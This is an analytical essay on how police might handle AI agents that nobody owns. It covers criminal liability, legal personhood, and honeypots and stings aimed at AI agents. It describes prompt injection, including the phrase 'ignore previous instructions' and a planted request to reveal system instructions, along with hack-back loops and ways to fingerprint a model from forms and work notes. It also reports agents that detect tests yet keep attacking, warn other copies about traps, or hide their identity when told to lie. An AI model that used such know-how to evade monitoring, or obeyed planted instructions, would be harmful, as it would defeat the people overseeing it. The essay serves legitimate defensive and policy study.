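Krook measures the gap by working through five scenarios, including an agent that turns to crime unprompted, a criminal user and a user whom nobody can identify. In each, he considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. The party in question is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten and is not liable in nine.

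These numbers make the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agent itself, counted once in each scenario. The tasker might be liable in all five, depending on what he or she knew. But an ownerless agent most resembles the cases where the agent turns to crime unprompted or nobody can find the user. In both, the tasker is the only person with much chance of being liable. Krook warns that police might feel strong pressure to blame taskers because there is nobody else to blame.

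### Strict liability

Krook proposes closing the gap by making users and taskers strictly liable where a risk is common knowledge, so that they could be guilty without intending harm or being careless. He also suggests that courts may come to expect taskers to check suspicious jobs. For instance, if an AI agent asked a tasker to accept a huge transfer of money, the tasker would have to find out why.

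The proposal would give people a reason to turn down suspicious work and give police something to bargain with. But it would punish people who know very little, for jobs that may pay about $25. They often could not tell that their employer was software, because RentAHuman labelled nearly all its job posters as human. A tasker renting a van cannot find out what four other taskers are doing, however careful he is. Only the platform can see all the jobs from one account, so it would make more sense to require the platform to screen them.

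Strict liability could also deprive police of evidence. A tasker who has committed no crime is an ordinary witness, and a court can usually order a witness to answer questions. If his errand is itself a crime, he can refuse to answer because he might incriminate himself. Prosecutors could offer him immunity, but they would be giving up the liability to get information he might have provided anyway. Limiting liability to taskers who knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that they were helping a crime would keep most of the prosecutors' bargaining power without turning innocent witnesses into suspects.

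Krook compares users of a dangerous agent to keepers of a wild animal. English law makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for the harm it causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A similar rule could cover someone who releases an agent and loses control of it. The rule would be useful if the agent had recently escaped from a known company, but much less useful if its owner had died or it had copied itself so many times that nobody could tell where it came from.

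Krook would also make developers strictly liable when their agents cause society-wide harm, as the law does for some chemical pollution. Developers are easier to find than users, better placed to prevent an escape, and can afford to pay. The main objection is that strict liability could punish a developer for something that no reasonable precaution would have stopped, such as a stranger removing the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Krook acknowledges that people still find ways around safeguards despite years of research.

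### Making the agent itself answerable

Another approach is to place legal duties on the agent. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents are becoming subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with the law or break it, whether or not the law recognises them as persons. New laws on advanced AI in California and New York refer to AI conduct that, if a human did it, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft". That wording lets lawmakers describe the harm without deciding whether software can have a guilty mind.

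Some legal scholars want developers to build agents that follow the law. This is a sensible way to prevent crimes, but it does little about an agent that has already ignored its training or whose safeguards somebody has removed.

Full legal personhood would let a court convict the agent, but Krook doubts this would achieve anything. Someone could replace a punished copy with another, and punishing every copy of the model would shut down many that had done nothing wrong. It is also unclear what prison or shame would mean to software without a body. These objections are strong against punishment as a deterrent but weaker against shutting an agent down, which stops the harm whether or not the agent minds. However, police can shut down an agent without making it a legal person.

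A more practical version would give a group of agents something like a company. Krook describes a proposal by Yonathan Arbel and two colleagues for an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would hold money, sign contracts and tie all its agents to an identified person. A court could fine or bankrupt the A-corp. This might work for agents whose owners register them, but an agent with no owner would have nobody to register it, and one that made its money from crime would have little reason to seek the status.

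Legal personhood could even make ownerless agents harder to stop. Kolt expects agents to use contracts and courts as they take on more complicated work. An agent that could sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name would need fewer human intermediaries, so any law granting such rights would also have to require an identifiable person to answer for the agent.

### Rights that software does not have

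Police would also be free of some limits that protect human suspects. An AI agent has no right to silence, so investigators who seized a copy could read its stored instructions and question it as often as they liked. Its answers might be false, but investigators could check them against its logs or ask a second copy the same question. The agent also could not plead entrapment, the defence that police induced a crime the defendant would not otherwise have committed. A tasker or developer on trial could still claim these protections.

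An ownerless agent runs on machines that belong to people and companies, who have their own rights. A hacked computer also holds its owner's private files, and a rented server may hold other customers' data. A warrant to copy or remove the agent should not let police search everything else. In the Silk Road case, the judge refused to exclude evidence from the Icelandic server because Ulbricht had never said the server was his. There may be nobody to claim an ownerless agent's files, but the machine's owner could still claim the machine.

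Police also have to consider that a seemingly ownerless agent may have an owner. Someone might be hiding behind it, or a company might not have noticed that the agent was its own, as happened at OpenAI. If investigators searched without a warrant because they believed nobody's rights were at stake, the owner's lawyers could ask a court to exclude the evidence.

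## Stings and honeypots aimed at AI agents

If nobody owns an AI agent, police can still try to deceive the agent. The officers who ran Hansa, or posed as a moderator on Silk Road, relied on people being unable to check whom they were dealing with. An agent that rents computers and hires strangers online has the same difficulty checking. In experiments, fake targets and fake offers have worked on AI systems, sometimes better than on people, though few of these tests were done outside a laboratory.

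### Telling AI agents from people and scripts

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost any visitor is suspicious. Most visitors are scripts, simple programs that try the same passwords on millions of machines. A honeypot for AI agents has to pick out the few visitors that can understand text, then rule out the humans among them.

The usual way to trap an AI agent is prompt injection, which means planting text for the agent to read and mistake for an instruction. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* compares this to a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash. The worker would refuse, but a language model may obey because it receives its orders and everything else it reads as the same kind of text.

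*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early public test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The researchers adapted a common honeypot that imitates a server open to remote logins. In its welcome text, files and replies to commands, they planted a message that scripts would ignore but that asked any language model to type a meaningless command. If a visitor typed the command, the honeypot asked it to reveal its original instructions.

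The second test measured how quickly a visitor replied. In the laboratory, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most scripts were as fast as the agents, so a visitor had to pass both tests to count as a confirmed AI agent.

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts to break in, only eight of them from potential AI agents. One visitor obeyed the planted message but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed a total of 16.6 million attempts by December 2025, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed. The 14 came from seven internet addresses. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) put the total at more than 21 million attempts by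 early 2026, but still only 14 potential agents, or about one in every 1.5 million attempts.

AI attackers may be more common than these counts suggest. The honeypot imitated an ordinary server, which a capable agent might not bother to attack. It also could detect only agents that obeyed the planted message, which newer models seldom do.

### Planted instructions stop working

In 2024, planting instructions for an attacker's AI agent to read looked like a strong defence. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that offered attackers an easy decoy, such as a file server anyone could log in to. Once an agent had broken in, Mantis hid instructions in the server's reply. These could trap the agent in a loop that wasted its owner's money, or make it open its own machine to the defender. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time against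 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was tested only on isolated machines. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposed similar loops, along with decoys that exploit models' biases and limited memory.

Two years later, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, used a published prompt injection to try to get five recent models to report which model they were. None gave its true name in 30 runs. All five recognised the planted text as an attack, and in more than half of the 21 runs the researchers checked for this, the agent then called the machine a trap. The agents kept attacking it anyway but warned their operator.

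The researchers had much more success when the agent had to identify its model to continue its task. Their decoy held passwords that the agent was seeking, but it would open a connection only if the agent filled in a form that included the name of its model. The form contained no orders addressed to an AI. The agents gave their true model in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the question as hostile during the attack.

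Other decoys released nothing until the agent wrote short work notes. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include, so the researchers could compare the notes with samples from known models. Using both the form and the notes, they identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs. In a smaller test with six models, they told the agents to lie about their identity. They could then identify the model from the form only 8% of the time, but from the notes 77% of the time, compared with 81% from the notes when the agents had no such instruction.

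Police can't tell from a model's name who is running it, or whether anyone is. The name may lead them to a company that can search its records for the customer, and if the model's files are public, police can download a copy and study it. The first small deployment on the open internet recorded real attacks, including some by a model the researchers had not prepared for, but they have not published a total.

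Hacking back is harder to justify than identifying a visitor, because an ownerless agent may be running on a stranger's hacked computer. A defender who took over that computer would be breaking into a victim's machine.

### Bait that works on people and bait that works on models

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study in which Prinos, Brush and Denton gave 21 AI models a questionnaire that other researchers had designed for human hackers. Each model reviewed 174 items, such as file listings and web server records, and marked what it would attack and what it would avoid. The models fell for the decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers. They also found real weaknesses more often than the humans did (77.6% compared with 44%).

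People often avoid bait that looks too obvious, such as a file called passwords.txt. The models often identified such bait as a trap in their reasoning, but attacked it anyway in 73% of those cases. But the decoys did not significantly change how often the models picked real targets, whereas people picked real targets 22% less often when decoys were present.

The questionnaire probably exaggerates this difference. A model risks nothing by marking another line, whereas an agent in a real attack risks exposure whenever it touches something. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered in a single step, with no tools or memory. He also mentions a conflicting result from the security company Tracebit, which found that AI attackers succeeded much less often if told that decoys might be present. Horizon3.ai sells security products and has an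 interest in the subject, but its figures agree with the results of a more realistic test.

*Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a system protected by decoys with an equally secure one that has none. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) at least compares web applications with and without decoys. Before each attack, an AI model read the application's source code and planned fake pages and passwords. Anyone who touched one of these, or tried an attack where the model had predicted one, was silently moved to an isolated copy of the application and, as on Hansa, carried on as if nothing had changed.

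| Attacker | Applications | Broken into without decoys | Broken into with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real break-ins. In the second row, none of the runs with decoys that the researchers recorded ended in a break-in, though nine of the 40 planned runs were invalid or never took place. In about half of all the runs with decoys, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy instead of the real target. Across these runs and a second set with extra defences, it reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those 30, it had correctly labelled something else as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so how often decoys work varies a lot between attackers.

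The researchers did not compare their method with simply blocking suspicious visitors. Blocking might have protected the applications just as well, though it would not have let anyone watch the attacker. The system also started with the information that all the attacker's traffic came from one source. On the open internet, an agent could return from a new address and be treated as a new visitor.

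A convincing decoy can keep an agent busy for longer. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) used language models to make up a honeypot server's reply to each request. In laboratory tests, AI attackers sent these honeypots an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for decoys that followed fixed rules. In most cases, the attackers identified the language-model honeypots as decoys well under 40% of the time.

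Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and agents spot decoys far more often when they have been told what to look for. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so its failure to take the bait in a honeypot is weak evidence that it is harmless. Suspicion may also lead an agent to pass over real targets and honest suppliers.

### A bogus seller of computing power

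An ownerless agent needs computing power and money, so investigators can use these as bait. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys that look like clusters of AI chips, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets where an agent looking for resources would find them. They think this could be one of the few early warnings of agents operating outside human control. But they also say nobody knows how to distinguish such an agent from one working independently for a human owner. A decoy might catch either kind, so police would still have to look for an owner.

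A fake supplier could learn more than a decoy that waits for a break-in. If an agent rents a machine from police, the police can see the files it stores there and may be able to read its instructions and find its wallet's private key. They could also keep the agent running while they trace its payments and other copies.

Something close to this happened by accident. In August 2026, SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reported that someone had found a honeypot imitating an AI service and included it in a supposedly free service for running language models. A real coding agent connected to it and sent its session history, the contents of folders and a list of the tools it could use. The honeypot only recorded this data, but a hostile operator could have sent back instructions. The agent probably had an ordinary owner who wanted to save money, so the case shows how much a supplier can learn about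 an agent but is not evidence that a rogue agent would choose such a supplier.

Fake AI services attract plenty of visitors. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes an earlier project, HIVE-AI, whose imitations of five AI services received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 internet addresses in 20 days. The address count doesn't measure how many of the visitors were AI agents.

### A bogus employer or tasker

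Police could also offer work to an agent that advertises its services. Posing as an employer, they could ask for samples, set a task that reveals which model the agent uses, and pay in cryptocurrency that investigators can trace. Pasquini and colleagues demanded work notes from attackers, and that demand would seem even more natural coming from a customer. But police would have little reason to try this on an agent that earns money only from honest services, and their payment could help keep it running.

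An officer posing as a tasker would have an easier time, because an agent hiring through RentAHuman cannot meet the applicants. The officer would see the job, the messages and the payment, and might learn where a package is or who owns the building where equipment needs repair. One job might reveal very little, but an officer who is reliable and always available could get more.

The main difficulty is finding the right agent to work for. Most agents on such a site work for people or companies, so an officer who accepted jobs at random would mostly run ordinary errands. Police would first need a lead, such as a wallet linked to a crime. No police force has announced a sting of this kind against an ownerless agent, so the case for it rests on experiments in which people or other software tricked agents that were doing business.

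### Agents that ran shops and went shopping

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and employees talked the model into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days.

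Anthropic repeated the experiment later that year with newer models, better tools for tracking costs and a second AI agent as manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but the manager was no tougher than the shopkeeper and approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that training the models to be helpful had made them too eager to please. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who had a version of the shop in their newsroom, used forged board documents to persuade it to give its goods away.

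Those customers knew they were testing an AI, and losing money on snacks is a mild penalty. A fraudster's agent might have stricter instructions. Even so, the forged documents are close to what an undercover officer would use, and the agent being tested had no independent way to find out who had written them.

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, also from 2025, AI agents played both the customers, who were looking for restaurants and builders, and the businesses. Some businesses invented awards, claimed that competitors were unsafe or planted instructions in their descriptions. The planted instructions led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every kind of manipulation. Most models also tended to accept the first offer they received without comparing it with others.

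The planted instructions would probably work less well on current models, as they did for Pasquini and colleagues. Agents' habit of taking the first reasonable offer is more useful to police. They can run a fast, cheap supplier that does what it promises, and don't need to trick the agent into anything.

### No fear of prison, but many copies

The FBI got Hector Monsegur to cooperate through his fear of prison and his family ties, and an agent has neither. Officers could offer to keep an agent running in return for information, but they would have no good way of knowing whether it cared about being kept running. They also couldn't send it back to its associates as easily as the FBI sent Monsegur, unless they controlled what it wrote.

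Investigators who capture a copy of an AI agent can test a deception on it repeatedly. If a lure fails, they can restore the copy to its earlier state, with no memory of the attempt, and try different wording. They can't do this with a human suspect, who would remember the first trick, and a lure that works on one member of a gang may not work on another.

Pasquini and colleagues already design traps this way. They let agents attack a decoy in the laboratory and had another AI model judge whether the decoy could tell the attackers apart. Then, posing as each agent's operator, they asked it whether it had suspected a trap and why it had behaved as it did. They used the answers to improve the decoy before the next round.

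Repeated tests also let police estimate how reliable a lure is. If a lure works with probability *p* each time, the chance that it works in all of 20 independent tests is *p*^20, which is below 5% when *p* is less than about 0.86. After 20 successes in a row, police could therefore be fairly confident that the lure works at least 86% of the time on that copy under those conditions. No one could measure an individual gang member's reactions nearly as precisely.

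Copies of one agent are likely to share its weaknesses, since they run on the same model. Even models from different companies have some habits in common. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, 13 of the 15 models at some point used the name of the same retired Claude model as a false identity.

However, the conditions may not stay the same. Copies that have been running for months have different memories and may have received different instructions. Agents can also warn one another. In the prompt injection tests, one agent ended its report by advising other agents to treat the server as a trap. If copies share such warnings as readily as the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared messages, a lure might work on the first copy and fail on the rest, so police might do better to use it on many copies at once.

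Police also need access to the agent's model to test the agent. If the agent was using a company's model over the internet, a seized server may hold the agent's instructions and memory but not the model, and police would need the company's help. If the model's files are on the server or freely available, police can run the tests themselves.

So far, this is an idea based on laboratory work with cooperative researchers and known models. Nobody has published a case in which police captured a copy of an ownerless agent and used it to catch others.

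### AI personas as undercover officers

Police have started using AI for undercover work against people. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* describes Overwatch, a product from the New York company Massive Blue that uses invented personas to chat with suspects over text and social media and collect information about them. Police departments near the US-Mexico border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it, according to contracts and messages that 404 Media obtained through public records requests.

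The intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists. 404 Media calls the technology unproven and secretive, and reports that it had led to no known arrests by the summer before the article appeared. Undercover work can take years, as it did on DarkMarket, so the lack of known arrests doesn't prove the technology is useless, but departments that spend this much should be able to show some results.

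The more serious objection is about who gets targeted. Undercover work takes a lot of a human officer's time, so police have a reason to save it for serious suspects. An AI persona can talk to many people at once at little extra cost, which makes it tempting to use on people who are only protesting. A persona that encourages someone to break the law could also give the defendant an entrapment argument, and its makers may find it hard to explain why it wrote what it did.

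These objections are weaker if the other party is an AI agent with no owner, since no one's private life or political views are at stake. An AI persona could play a seller of computing power or a willing tasker in hundreds of conversations, at any hour and at the speed an agent expects. But police often would not know beforehand whether they were talking to an agent or a person, so they would need the same approval and record-keeping as for an operation against people.

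An AI persona would share the weaknesses that police hope to exploit in the agent it chats with. The agent could plant instructions in its messages, try to talk the persona into concessions or work out which model the persona runs on. Massive Blue's personas face human suspects, most of whom have never tried to manipulate a language model. An ownerless agent might be much better at it, so a human officer should approve anything that spends money or reveals information about the case.
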